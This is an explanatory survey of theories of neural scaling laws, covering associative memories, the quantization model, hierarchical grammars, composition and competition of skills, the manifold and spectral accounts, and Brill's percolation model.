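Associative memories are a good test of the assumption that every quantum takes up equal room. An associative memory is a network that stores pairs, such as countries and their capitals, the example used in *Sharp Capacity Scaling of Spectral Optimizers in Learning Associative Memory* (2026). Every country and every capital has its own random vector with d coordinates. The network is a single d × d table of numbers, and each pair adds a pattern to it with some weight. Given the vector for France, the network returns the capital whose vector fits best. Random vectors are never exactly perpendicular, so every other stored pair adds noise, and the network recalls a pair only if its weight is large enough relative to this noise.

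Cabannes, Dohmatob and Bietti analyzed this design in *Scaling Laws for Associative Memories* (2023), which *A Tale of Tails* (2024) treats as a version of Hutter's model with limited memory. Training sets the weights, which determine which pairs the network has learned. A single step of gradient descent from an empty table gives each pair a weight roughly proportional to its frequency, so the network learns the common pairs first, and the analysis doesn't have to assume this order.

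This rule uses the memory poorly when there are only a few possible answers, because the common pairs produce noise that drowns out the rare ones. A rough calculation gives an error proportional to d^(−α/(2(1+α))). Giving equal weight to every pair seen so far, which resembles what the widely used training algorithm Adam does, works much better. *A Tale of Tails* reports that it achieves an exponent of α, the best possible with random vectors. For α = 0.5, cutting the error to a tenth would require d to be 100 times larger, instead of a million times larger under the first rule. The training algorithm can therefore change the exponent even if the data and the network design stay the same.

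Even the best of these exponents is inconsistent with the quantization model. The table has N = d² entries, so an exponent of α in d is only α/2 in N. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) explains that Cabannes and co-workers considered a small, fixed number of possible answers, as in sorting inputs into a few classes, which leaves most of the table of little use. If every input has its own answer, as with capitals, the maximum number of facts p satisfies p · log p = d²/2 for large d. A million entries therefore hold about 46,000 facts, or 21 entries per fact, and 100 million entries hold about 3.3 million facts, or 30 entries per fact. The number of entries per fact rises so slowly that treating it as constant is a good approximation here, although these facts are simple associations and not algorithms.

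### Networks that can express more sub-tasks

The models so far assume that every network could in principle learn every sub-task, but some designs can't represent certain computations exactly, however large the network is. Transformers are good at looking up earlier parts of a text but struggle to keep track of something that changes over many steps, such as which cup hides a ball while someone keeps swapping the cups. Recurrent networks carry a running summary from token to token, which helps with tracking, but the summary has a limited size and loses details. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines the two designs by replacing three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones. It also extends the quantization model to explain why this might help with ordinary text.

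In the extended model, each sub-task has a probability ε of being inexpressible for a given design, regardless of how common it is. A network can still approximate an inexpressible sub-task, for example by memorizing frequent cases, but this may take more parameters (C′ instead of C), more examples (τ′ instead of τ), or leave some of the loss in place (a reduction of Δ′ instead of Δ). The data law becomes

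L(D) − L∞ ∝ [(1 − ε) · Δ · τ^(α/(1+α)) + ε · Δ′ · τ′^(α/(1+α))] · D^(−α/(1+α)),

and the parameter law changes in a similar way, with an average cost per sub-task of C + ε(C′ − C). A more expressive design has a smaller ε, which lowers the curve without changing its slope. The slope stays the same because inexpressible sub-tasks are equally likely everywhere in the list. If they were concentrated among the rare sub-tasks, it could change as well.

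A more expressive network can therefore do better even on tasks that a less expressive one can already do. If it needs fewer parameters for tracking, it has more left for storing facts.

To test the model, Merrill and colleagues trained transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids in seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, each with five amounts of data. When they fitted all the constants freely, the exponents of the three designs were statistically indistinguishable, but the other constants were too uncertain to compare. They then set both exponents, α_N and α_D, to 0.22 for every design. The constant that multiplies the data term was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. With these values, the transformer would need about 1.8 times as much data as the hybrid to make the data term equally small. They found no clear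 difference in the irreducible loss or in the constant for parameters.

This agrees with the version of the model in which inexpressible sub-tasks only require more examples. For instance, the gap between the two constants would follow if the hybrid could express every sub-task and 8 percent of them took the transformer 100 times as many examples. Many other combinations fit equally well, and nobody has identified the sub-tasks. Using the same value for α_N and α_D also fits poorly with the quantization model, which predicts α_D = 0.18 if α_N = 0.22.

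The advantage carries over to larger models. A hybrid with 7 billion parameters matched a comparable transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, with 49 percent fewer training tokens, and matched its loss on web text with 35 percent fewer.

It is less certain that expressiveness causes the better scaling. Hybrids with Mamba2, a less expressive type of recurrent layer, scaled worse, as the theory predicts. But Merrill and colleagues also tested hybrids without a feature that lets recurrent layers reverse the sign of stored information. Accuracy on the longest artificial tracking task fell from nearly perfect to 36 percent, yet scaling on text hardly changed. If the ability to track long sequences of changes were responsible for the better scaling, removing the feature should have made scaling noticeably worse. They suggest that the layers may have some other benefit, or that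 even the reduced version may express things that a transformer can't. They also warn against reading much into the model's precise exponents and constants.

### Doubts about the quantization model

Michaud and colleagues consider their riskiest assumption to be that everything a network learns is discrete. In the language models they examined, the loss on most tokens improved at several scales instead of dropping once. Their theory can account for this if those tokens are polygenic, meaning that several learned pieces help predict each one, but they concede that it might be simpler to assume that learning is smooth. Sharp drops on single tokens could also be noise. Training several networks of each size from different random starting points could test this.

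The exponents don't depend on strict discreteness, since the shape of the individual drops hardly affects the total. But without discreteness, the claim that networks consist of countable modules would no longer hold. Michaud and colleagues hoped that researchers could understand a network by listing its quanta, and this depends on discreteness much more than the scaling law does.

These models may also misdescribe the trade-off between parameters and data. In the quantization model, the number of quanta learned is the smaller of N/C and a constant times D^(1/(1+α)), so extra parameters don't help when data are the bottleneck. In practice, a larger network usually gets more out of the same data, so developers can make up for a shortage of one resource with more of the other. The model of Nam and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because extra parameters only make room for skills that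 the network has had no time to learn. Letting the threshold τ fall as N grows could help, but none of these derivations explains why τ would fall or predicts how fast.

Their last main doubt is whether quanta are independent. In the model, quanta are separate items whose order depends only on how often the network uses them. Ren and colleagues partly answer this doubt, since their student network learns the directions almost independently even though its neurons can interfere with each other. In their teacher network, however, no direction builds on another. Michaud and colleagues suggest that it may make more sense to arrange quanta in a hierarchy, in which a network can't learn even a frequently used skill until it has learned that skill's prerequisites.

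## Sub-tasks built out of simpler ones

A network may need some skills before it can learn others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the quantization model for leaving such dependencies largely unexplored. A prediction may also require several skills at once, and learning one skill may speed up or hinder learning another.

### Grammars as a source of sub-tasks

A context-free grammar produces sequences by repeatedly replacing symbols according to rules. "Context-free" means that the options for replacing a symbol don't depend on its neighbors. A probabilistic grammar also gives each option a probability, as in this tiny example:

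- Sentence → Person Action
- Person → "my sister" (probability 0.75) or "our neighbor" (0.25)
- Action → "drinks tea" (0.5) or "plays chess" (0.5)

The grammar produces four sentences, and "my sister plays chess" has a probability of 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The grammar's rules are the sub-tasks. A learner sees only the words and has to discover the hidden symbols, for instance by working out that "my sister" and "our neighbor" are interchangeable.

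Cagnetta, Kang and Wyart (2025), in *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features*, study larger, randomly chosen grammars of this kind. Each grammar has h levels of v symbols each. Every hidden symbol has m rules, and in their experiments each rule replaces it with a pair of symbols from the level below. No two hidden symbols produce the same pair. After h rounds of replacement, the sequence has 2^h tokens.

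They assume that a network learns a rule once it has enough data to detect the rule's statistical effect above the sampling noise. Pairs that come from the same hidden symbol have the same statistical relation to the rest of the sequence. For example, half of the sentences that begin with "my sister" and half of those that begin with "our neighbor" might end with "drinks tea". A network that groups such pairs can treat each group as a single symbol and learn the next level up.

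### Classification, where frequency sets the exponent

In classification, the network receives the whole sequence and predicts the symbol at the top. If all rules are equally probable, it learns them all at around v · m^h examples, and the error falls in a single S-shaped drop. The hierarchy alone therefore doesn't produce a power law here.

Cagnetta and colleagues then gave the rules on one level a Zipf distribution. A rule with probability f takes v · m^(h−1) / f examples to learn, so the network learns the rare rules later, and the error eventually falls as D^(−α/(1+α)). Hutter's memorizing learner has the same exponent, but memorization isn't the cause here, because the sequences far outnumber the rules. With two levels and v = m = 25, for example, 1,250 rules produce 390,625 different sequences.

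A deeper grammar has the same exponent but needs far more data before the power law begins, because the factor v · m^(h−1) rises from 625 for this grammar to 390,625 for one with four levels. Deep convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, matched both predictions. The curve was similar when the Zipf distribution applied to the top level instead of the bottom one.

The exponent stays the same even though the network must recognize every pair in a sequence to classify it. If a sequence has eight pairs and the network has a 70 percent chance of recognizing each, it classifies only 6 percent of sequences correctly. At 99 percent, its error is 7.7 percent, almost eight times the 1 percent error on a single pair, because two unknown pairs rarely occur in the same sequence. When few pairs are unknown, requiring all eight therefore multiplies the error by a nearly constant factor,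 which raises the curve without changing its slope.

### Next-token prediction, where depth sets the exponent

To predict the last token from the others, a model can use the correlations between them. The last token correlates most strongly with its partner in the same pair, less strongly with the tokens under the same symbol two levels up, and so on. Weaker correlations take more examples to detect. In *Towards a theory of how the structure of language is acquired*, Cagnetta and Wyart (2024) calculated that detecting the correlations at level ℓ takes about v · m^(2ℓ−1) / (1 − m/v) examples. Each further level multiplies this number by m², because each of the two branches connecting the tokens involves one more choice among m rules.

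Every level also lets the network use more of the context and rule out more candidates for the last token. The table applies the formulas to a grammar with v = 32 and m = 8. With unlimited levels, an average of 1.28 candidates would remain.

| Levels learned | Examples needed | Context tokens used | Remaining candidates, on average | Excess above 1.28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 32 | 30.7 |
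| 1 | 340 | 1 | 8.7 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 3 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 1.4 million | 7 | 1.7 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 89 million | 15 | 1.4 | 0.11 |

From the first level on, each row takes 64 times as much data as the one before and leaves about a quarter of the excess. This is a ladder of classes, each harder by a constant factor and lighter by a constant factor, so it gives a power law. Its exponent is log(4)/log(64) = 1/3, or in general

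α_D = log(v/m) / (2 · log m).

The loss depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, so it falls more slowly at first and approaches this slope only when few candidates remain.

If the rules on the bottom level follow a Zipf distribution, the steps become less distinct. The network learns the common rules of each level before the rare ones, but the rarest rule always takes m^(1+α) times as much data as the most common one. Successive levels therefore stay a factor of m² apart, and the exponent doesn't change. The Zipf distribution affects only the irreducible loss and the local shape of the curve. Cagnetta and colleagues checked this by training transformers on the grammar in the table, with rule probabilities ranging from all equal to a single rule per symbol. The loss approached the predicted slope each time.

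Over a limited range of data, though, rule frequencies can still set the slope of the loss curve. With 32 rules per symbol and α = 1, the network needs 1,024 times as much data to learn the rarest rule as the most common one. While it is learning the pairs on the first level, its loss approaches the next plateau as D^(−α/(1+α)), as in classification, so measuring only this part of the curve would give the frequency exponent.

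In both tasks, the power law comes from a heavy tail of learning times, as the sub-task explanation requires. The sub-tasks in the tail are rare rules in classification and deep rules in next-token prediction. Deep rules are hard to learn, even though every sequence uses them, because their signal in the tokens is weak.

There is some evidence that networks learn level by level. Cagnetta and Wyart found that transformers with a shortened context stopped improving after the corresponding step, and saw a similar leveling-off with Shakespeare's plays and Wikipedia articles. In convolutional networks, the internal representations stopped changing when interchangeable pairs were swapped, at about the predicted amounts of data. Cagnetta and Wyart did not prove that gradient descent leads to this strategy. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026)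 has since proved that a deep network can learn such grammars, by analyzing the training of one layer and then chaining the layers together. Real sentences are less regular because their trees vary in shape and some of their rules depend on context.

### Texts that need several skills at once

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, consider a looser kind of composition, in which a passage requires several skills that don't build on one another. Their example is a sentence by the computer scientist Terry Winograd: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." To work out who "they" are, a reader has to resolve a pronoun, understand "because", and know something about councils and demonstrations.

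Their argument makes three main assumptions:

1. Each passage requires k skills, drawn at random from a long list.
2. Multiple-choice questions can test whether a network understands a passage, and its average loss on them closely follows its excess loss, meaning the loss above the irreducible level.
3. The excess loss falls with scale as a power law, as Hoffmann and colleagues measured.

Arora and Goyal define competence on a skill as the share of passages requiring that skill on which the network answers correctly. A network that fails on 10 percent of all passages need not fail at a similar rate on each skill, since its failures could be concentrated on a few skills. They use random graph theory to show that this concentration is limited. Each failed passage involves k randomly chosen skills, so a large set of failures has to be spread over many skills.

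If a network fails on 10 percent of passages and each passage requires 16 skills, their inequality guarantees that at least 80 percent of skills have a failure rate of at most 24 percent. This limit rises to 31 percent with 8 skills per passage and 40 percent with 4, and with only 2 there is no guarantee. The theory therefore predicts that, at the same loss, a network learns more from text that combines many skills.

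The same argument extends to combinations of skills. If we join passages in pairs and count a joined passage as failed when the network fails on either half, the failure rate roughly doubles. But each joined passage contains 2k skills, which we can treat as k random pairs. If the excess loss then halves, joined passages fail about as often as single passages did before, and the earlier guarantee for single skills holds for pairs. In general, dividing the excess loss by j gives groups of j skills the guarantee that single skills had.

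Under the scaling law Arora and Goyal use, ten times more parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss. Competence on single skills therefore extends to pairs after one tenfold increase, to groups of four after two, and to groups of eight after three. In their example, there are 10,000 skills, and a network does well on single skills after training on 10 billion tokens. A larger network trained on 10 trillion tokens would do well on most groups of eight. There are about 10^32 such groups if order counts, so the training data can't have included more than a tiny fraction of them.

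Arora and Goyal assume the power law, so their argument doesn't explain it. Their proof depends only on how much the excess loss has fallen, so it would work equally well if the decline were exponential. It also doesn't require skills to be learned at separate times, because competence is a percentage that can rise gradually. The sub-task explanation derives the loss from the skills a network has learned, whereas Arora and Goyal start with the loss and work out what it implies about skills.

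Random mixing is a strong assumption, because skills in real text cluster by subject. Arora and Goyal allow for separate clusters, such as science or finance, but their theory can't predict how fast the loss falls within each one. The guarantee also covers most combinations but doesn't identify which ones, so a network could still fail on any particular combination.

### Skills that compete during training

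Even logically unrelated skills can affect each other, because they share the same weights. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two parity puzzles, which ask whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. One puzzle appeared a tenth as often as the other. It took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long it would have taken if learning time were proportional to 1/frequency. Rapid progress on the rare puzzle began just as the network finished learning the common one. The researchers call this the Domino effect and explain it with three progressively simpler models.

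In the *Geometry model*, each skill is a direction in the space of all weights. The skill level s_k measures how far training has moved the weights in that direction, with 1 as the target, and the loss is the sum of p_k · (1 − s_k)². How long a skill takes to learn depends on the training algorithm. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a skill's learning time is proportional to 1/p_k, as in the quantization model. Sign descent uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Adam's behavior is somewhere between the two.

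The Domino effect occurs because each weight's update depends on the sign of its gradient, not the size. Suppose that at some weight the common skill contributes +0.9 to the gradient and the rare skill −0.1. The sum is positive, so the weight moves exactly as it would without the rare skill. As the network masters the common skill, that skill's contribution shrinks toward zero, and the rare skill starts to determine the signs. The network then learns the rare skill at full speed, even though its gradient is small.

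In simulations with sign descent, the rare skill never took more than about twice as long to learn as the common one, however rare it was. With plain gradient descent, the ratio of the learning times grew in proportion to the ratio of the frequencies, and with Adam it grew more slowly. In a related toy problem, Liu and colleagues gave each part of the loss its own weight. The Domino effect disappeared and sign descent reduced all the parts at the same pace, which supports the explanation.

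The *Resource model* replaces the individual weights with a pool that the skills share. If u_k = 1 − s_k is the part of skill k still to be learned, then

du_k/dt = −η · p_k · u_k / (p_1 · u_1 + p_2 · u_2 + … + W),

where η is a learning rate and W stands for resources lost to noise and overshooting. Each skill's share is proportional to its current gradient, so a skill that the network has mastered frees its share for the others.

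The *Domino model* is the extreme case, with no waste and each skill vastly more frequent than the next. The network learns the skills one after another, each in the same amount of time, so the number of skills learned grows in proportion to S. The loss gap therefore falls as S^(−α), instead of S^(−α/(1+α)) as in the quantization model. For α = 0.5, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many steps, compared with 1,000 times in the quantization model. The exponents for steps and parameters are equal. Liu and colleagues consider this closer to the re-fitted values for Chinchilla, which are about 0.35 for parameters and 0.37 for data.

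A Zipf distribution doesn't meet the condition of the Domino model, because skills far down the list have almost the same frequency as their neighbors. The Resource model can handle this case. Its solution implies that learning the first n skills takes a time proportional to

c · n + W / p_n,

where c is a constant that depends on α. The first term is the Domino rule and the second is the rule of the quantization model. Since 1/p_n grows faster than n, the second term always wins in the end.

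When this happens depends on the waste, W. Liu and colleagues matched the Resource model to their simulations with W = 0.003 for sign descent and W = 0.08 for Adam with its usual settings. For α = 0.5, the second term overtakes the first after more than 100,000 skills with sign descent and after about 160 with Adam. These values come from toy simulations, and a language model's could be very different. Still, the exponent for steps can drop from α to α/(1+α) during training even though the data stay the same. Noisier gradients and smaller batches increase W, which makes the drop happen earlier.

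Liu and colleagues also trained networks on 500 parity puzzles with Zipf frequencies. With the best-performing Adam settings, the exponents for steps and parameters mostly fell between α/(1+α) and α. All three models are limited because they leave out overfitting and assume that each example belongs to a single skill.

### The order of learning

The Resource model can also include dependencies between skills, through a factor that keeps a skill's learning rate near zero until the network has learned that skill's prerequisites. Liu and colleagues simulated a chain of three skills in which the first was the rarest and the last the most common. The network learned them in the order of the chain, from rarest to most common.

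Real networks reuse skills in this way. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally frequent puzzles: the parity of two bits, the parity of two other bits, and the parity of all four. The network learned the third puzzle right after the first two. When they replaced the third puzzle with the parity of four unrelated bits, the network took much longer to learn it.

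Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, found a stronger effect with a 16-bit parity puzzle made of four 4-bit puzzles. When the training data included the four parts, 27 of 40 networks learned the whole puzzle. Without the parts, none of 40 did within two billion examples, though each training step contained just as many examples of the whole puzzle. Removing the data for one skill can therefore prevent a network from learning another, which is impossible in the quantization model.

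Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and prerequisites in one rule. The time a network takes to learn a quantum is proportional to κ/p, where p is the share of examples that need the quantum and κ is its difficulty given what the network can already do. They tested networks on "parent" functions and "child" functions defined in terms of the parents. When children were 1.1 times as frequent as parents, the networks learned the parents first. When children were five times as frequent, the networks learned most of the children first, apparently without using the parents. Whether a network builds one skill on another can therefore depend on the data mixture as well as on the skills themselves.

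### Sharpness and the exponent

If a prediction needs two quanta, its loss should fall in two steps. Minniti and colleagues observed this in a task that combined two parities. The loss first fell to about half a bit (0.35 nats), stayed there until the network learned the second parity, and then dropped sharply. The quantization model can explain tokens whose loss improves at several scales only if such staircases occur. The steps may not be perfectly sharp. *Scaling Laws from Sequential Feature Recovery* (2026) analyzes a solvable model in which a statistical procedure based on eigenvectors, rather than a trained network, recovers features one after another. The recovery thresholds are smooth in finite systems and become sharp only in the limit of infinite size.

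Composition also changes the exponent if it makes rarer skills systematically harder or easier. Minniti and colleagues suppose that the k-th quantum takes up room proportional to k^δ, instead of the constant amount in the quantization model. The parameter exponent α_N is then α/(1+δ). If the number of relevant examples needed to learn the quantum also grows as k^δ, the data exponent α_D is α/(1+α+δ). For α = 0.5, raising δ from 0 to 0.5 lowers α_N from 0.50 to 0.33 and α_D from 0.33 to 0.25. If rarer skills need less room and fewer examples because they reuse earlier ones, δ is negative and both exponents rise. Their experiments covered only δ = 0. The fitted parameter exponents were within 6 percent of the predictions, while the data exponents were off by 10 to 27 percent and depended on which part of the curve was used for the fit.

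A hierarchy might explain why skills follow a Zipf distribution. Suppose that each deeper level contains ten times as many skills as the one above, and that each skill is needed for predictions about 32 times less often. Skill frequencies then roughly follow a Zipf distribution with α = 0.5. Minniti and colleagues assume such a relation between the two rates rather than deriving it, so the value of α remains unexplained. To predict the exponent from a body of text, one would have to know how the difficulty of skills changes along the list, as well as how often the text requires them.

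## Continuous components and the source of the power law in data

In every model so far, a network learns separate units, such as facts, rules or skills. But the arithmetic works for parts of any kind, as long as enough of the loss comes from parts that the network learns very late. Two well-known accounts use parts that aren't skills. One uses the finer and finer detail of a smooth surface, and the other uses the directions in which data vary.

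### Resolving a surface

A photograph of a face has thousands of pixels, but most of the differences between face photographs come from a few factors, such as the angle of the head and the light. The photographs therefore lie close to a surface with few dimensions inside the space of all possible images. Mathematicians call such a surface a manifold, and its number of dimensions, d, is the intrinsic dimension of the data.

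Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, propose that a network divides this surface into small regions and fits a simple function in each. Their argument has three steps:

1. Divide a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 into small cubes with sides of length s. This takes s^(−d) small cubes, and the number of parameters N is proportional to the number of cubes.
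2. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces. Inside a small cube, a flat piece misses a smooth curved function by an amount proportional to s².
3. The squared error is then proportional to s⁴. Since s = N^(−1/d), the loss falls as N^(−4/d).

The cross-entropy gap has the same exponent, because it grows with the square of a small error in the predicted probabilities. The predicted exponent is therefore α_N = 4/d. Cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many parameters if d = 8 and 10,000 times as many if d = 16. The loss can fall faster if the function is simpler than a typical smooth one, so 4/d is a lower limit on α_N.

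The same reasoning applies to data. Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* that the distance from a new example to the nearest of D training examples shrinks as D^(−1/d), so α_D is also proportional to 1/d.

Sharma and Kaplan tested the theory by training "student" networks of various sizes to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs. They estimated d separately, from the distances between neighboring points in the students' last hidden layer, and found that 4/α_N matched it closely. When they replaced the squared error with the error to the power p, the exponent changed to about 2p/d, as predicted. The theory also fit a small image classifier well. Bahri and colleagues confirmed the 4/d rule for data scaling with teacher networks, but found a less clear relationship on standard image datasets.

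The theory does worse on language. The exponent of 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues measured implies d ≈ 53, but Sharma and Kaplan estimated a dimension of at least 90 inside a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. This is consistent with the lower limit but doesn't confirm the formula. The exponent of 0.348 that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, which allows for the irreducible loss, would imply d ≈ 11 and make the mismatch much larger. Estimates of d are also unreliable above about 20. Tokens from a single passage gave a dimension of only about 7, so text may not have one intrinsic dimension.

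One of their experiments suggests how data could have a high dimension and still give a fairly large exponent. They built a teacher that added a function of three inputs to an unrelated function of six. The dimension of the data was roughly the sum of the two parts' dimensions, but the scaling exponent was the one expected for the larger part alone. The student had apparently learned the two functions separately. If predicting text also splits into many parts, each with few dimensions, we can infer little about the exponent from the dimension of the whole, and the manifold theory would work for language only if it included sub-tasks.

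### Directions in the data

The second account starts from correlations in the data. For example, neighboring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar brightness. Statisticians can rewrite such data as a sum of patterns whose strengths are uncorrelated. Each pattern is a direction in the data, and its eigenvalue, λ_k, measures how much the data vary in that direction. The list of eigenvalues, from largest to smallest, is called the spectrum. In photographs, the first directions are broad patches of light and dark, and later ones add finer detail.

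Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, computed spectra for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, and for Wikipedia articles whose tokens they converted to lists of 768 numbers. From about the tenth eigenvalue on, both spectra roughly followed a power law for a few orders of magnitude. No gap separated informative directions from noise, so a model can always gain something by adding more directions.

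A short derivation shows how this leads to a scaling law. Suppose the correct answer is a sum of terms c_k · z_k, where z_k is the data's position along direction k, with variance λ_k. The model has to learn the coefficients c_k. If its current values are v_k, its average squared error is

L = λ_1 · (c_1 − v_1)² + λ_2 · (c_2 − v_2)² + …

Gradient descent with a small learning rate η changes v_k by 2η · λ_k · (c_k − v_k) in each step, so the remaining error in direction k shrinks exponentially. If all the v_k start at zero, the loss after S steps is

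L(S) = λ_1 · c_1² · e^(−4η · λ_1 · S) + λ_2 · c_2² · e^(−4η · λ_2 · S) + …

This is the same sum over easy and hard parts as before, with weight λ_k · c_k² and rate 4η · λ_k. Directions with smaller eigenvalues have lower rates and are therefore harder.

Suppose the weights fall as k^(−(1+α)) and the eigenvalues as k^(−q). After S steps, the model has learned roughly the first S^(1/q) directions. The rest have a combined weight proportional to S^(−α/q), so α_S = α/q.

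Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *A Dynamical Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out the full theory for models that use only N random mixtures of the directions and are trained on D examples. They found that α_N = α_D = α if α ≤ 2q. If all the coefficients c_k are about the same size, then q = 1 + α and α_S = α/(1+α), so the exponents for parameters and steps are exactly those of the quantization model.

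The exponent for data is α in the spectral account but α_D = α/(1+α) in the quantization model. In the spectral account, every example carries some information about every direction, so D examples are enough to determine about D coefficients. In the quantization model, most examples contain nothing about a given rare sub-task. For α = 0.5, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 times the data in the spectral account and 1,000 times in the quantization model. This difference is visible only when a model is trained to the end on a fixed data set. If the model sees each example once, D and S grow together, and α_S may determine how fast the gap shrinks in both theories.

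A coefficient also takes 22 times as many steps to reach 90 percent of its final value as to reach 10 percent, whereas a skill in the model of Nam and colleagues takes less than twice as many. A direction usually plays a small part in many examples, so the loss on a single example should fall slowly as many directions improve. Learning a sub-task that affects only a few examples should instead produce a short drop in the loss on those examples and no change elsewhere. Tracking the loss on individual tokens can therefore distinguish the two cases.

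### How the two accounts fit together

Bahri and colleagues connected the two accounts. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, the directions are waves of different lengths. Halving the wavelength gives 2^d times as many waves, and their combined weight shrinks by a constant factor that depends on how smooth the function is. The waves therefore form a series of classes like those that produced power laws earlier, with shorter waves as the harder classes. As a function of rank, the combined weight follows a power law with an exponent proportional to 1/d, as in the manifold account.

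They also described a power law that needs no heavy tail. If the number of parameters is fixed and the amount of data D grows, the loss eventually approaches a plateau, and its distance from that plateau falls as 1/D. Any sufficiently smooth training procedure should behave this way. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) calls such exponents of 1 trivial and stresses that they occur alongside the others. In its account, the exponent for the scarce resource depends on the data and the model, and the exponent for the plentiful resource is 1.

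In another experiment, Bahri and colleagues merged the 100 categories of an image collection into fewer, broader ones. This changed the loss but not α_D, whereas adding random noise to the images changed α_D substantially. If the categories were the sub-tasks, merging them should have affected α_D more. The result is easier to explain if the exponent depends mainly on the images. It doesn't rule out sub-tasks, though, since recognizing fur or wheels may be useful however the categories are grouped.

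Images with 3,072 pixel values can vary in at most 3,072 independent directions, yet larger networks keep improving. Maloney and colleagues found that passing the images through a layer of random weights and then a nonlinear function created additional directions that roughly continued the power law, while the random weights alone created none. They summarized this as "power-law in, power-law out". *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) has since analyzed how a power-law spectrum passes through random layers.

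### When a network learns new features

The derivation above kept the features z_k fixed and adjusted only their coefficients. Extremely wide networks can behave like this, but most networks also change their features during training. Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2025), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, extended their model with a second layer of weights that strengthens useful features.

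The effect depends on the difficulty of the task. If α_S would be above 1 with fixed features, learning features lowers the loss but leaves the exponent unchanged. If it would be below 1, which is more typical of real data, the exponent increases from α_S to

2α_S / (1 + α_S).

Small exponents therefore nearly double. In these harder tasks, so much of the answer lies in weak directions that the features keep growing and learning keeps accelerating. In easier tasks, the growth levels off. The exponent for parameters stays the same in both cases because the model can only recombine the N features it started with.

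Results from real networks partly matched the predictions. Networks that learned wave-like functions on a circle followed the predicted exponents closely. So did an image classifier trained on a million artificially generated handwritten digits, for which the predicted exponent rose from 0.30 to 0.46. With that increase, a tenfold improvement takes about 150 times as much training instead of about 2,150 times. For five million small synthetic images that imitate photographs, the predicted exponent rose from 0.075 to 0.14. The loss matched this exponent at first, then fell faster.

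The exponent therefore depends on more than the data. However, the theory covers squared error and plain gradient descent, while language models use cross-entropy and usually Adam or a similar optimizer. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) says it is unclear how theoretical models of scaling carry over to language models, and that uncertainty applies to this theory too.

### Brill's percolation model

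Some power laws in the loss arise without a power law in the data, but most of these theories assume one in the data and derive the loss's power law from it. This leaves open why photographs and text would have that structure. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (Brill, 2024) tries to derive it from percolation theory, which studies how randomly placed links join things into clusters. A standard example is water seeping through porous rock.

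The model has four steps:

1. Every possible input is a point on a grid with many dimensions.
2. Two neighboring points get a link if the same function gives the right answer for both. Choosing a chess move and continuing a sonnet, for example, call for different functions.
3. The format of the input, such as the spelling of words, has no systematic connection with the structure of the world. Brill therefore treats the links as random, each present with probability p.
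4. Linked points form clusters. Each cluster is a sub-task, and its share of the loss is proportional to its size.

If p is small, all clusters are small. Above a threshold p_c, one cluster spans the grid. Near the threshold, there are clusters of all sizes. In six or more dimensions, the number of clusters with s points is proportional to s^(−5/2) at the threshold. Brill concludes that the k-th largest cluster has a size proportional to k^(−2), which is a Zipf distribution with α = 1.

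This last step looks mistaken. Brill treats a cluster's rank as proportional to the share of points in clusters of its size s or larger, which falls as s^(−1/2). But a cluster's rank is the number of clusters at least as large, which falls as s^(−3/2). The size of the k-th largest cluster is therefore proportional to k^(−2/3), which falls much too slowly with k. On a large grid, nearly all points would lie in small clusters, and a network that had learned the thousand largest would still get almost everything wrong. Unless something else removes the small clusters or makes them easy, percolation doesn't explain the heavy tail.

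The rest of the model is still useful, because it shows how discrete and continuous parts can coexist. It has two regimes:

- **Many separate clusters (p at or below the threshold).** The network has to learn many functions, one for each cluster. Each large cluster is itself a surface with an intrinsic dimension of 4, so the network learns its function gradually, as in the manifold account. If it fits these functions quickly, the loss depends mainly on how many clusters it has learned, and the exponents are those of the quantization model. If it fits them slowly, the loss depends mainly on how well it has resolved the largest clusters.
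- **One dominant cluster (p above the threshold).** A single function covers most of the data, and the manifold account applies. The exponent gets smaller as the dimension of the cluster increases.

To test the model, Brill simulated sets of 316 clusters, each with 300 to 30 million points. The values to be predicted changed randomly from point to point along each cluster's branches. A simple program, which was given the cluster of every point, predicted each new point's value from the nearest training point. After Brill fitted one scale factor for each cluster, the loss across 50 random data sets followed the predicted curves for both parameters and data.

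This supports the step from cluster sizes to loss, but not the step from percolation to cluster sizes. Brill grew each cluster from a random starting point, which is more likely to lie in a large cluster, so the simulated clusters had α = 1 by construction. The test also didn't use a neural network.

Follow-up experiments placed a single cluster in ordinary space. Predicting from the nearest point gave a slope of −0.49, close to the expected −0.5. Neural networks were expected to give −1, but early attempts gave about −0.5 and −0.7. Changing the function being learned sometimes produced the expected slope, but only over a narrow range of data. It is hard to tell whether the theory was wrong or the networks were poorly trained.

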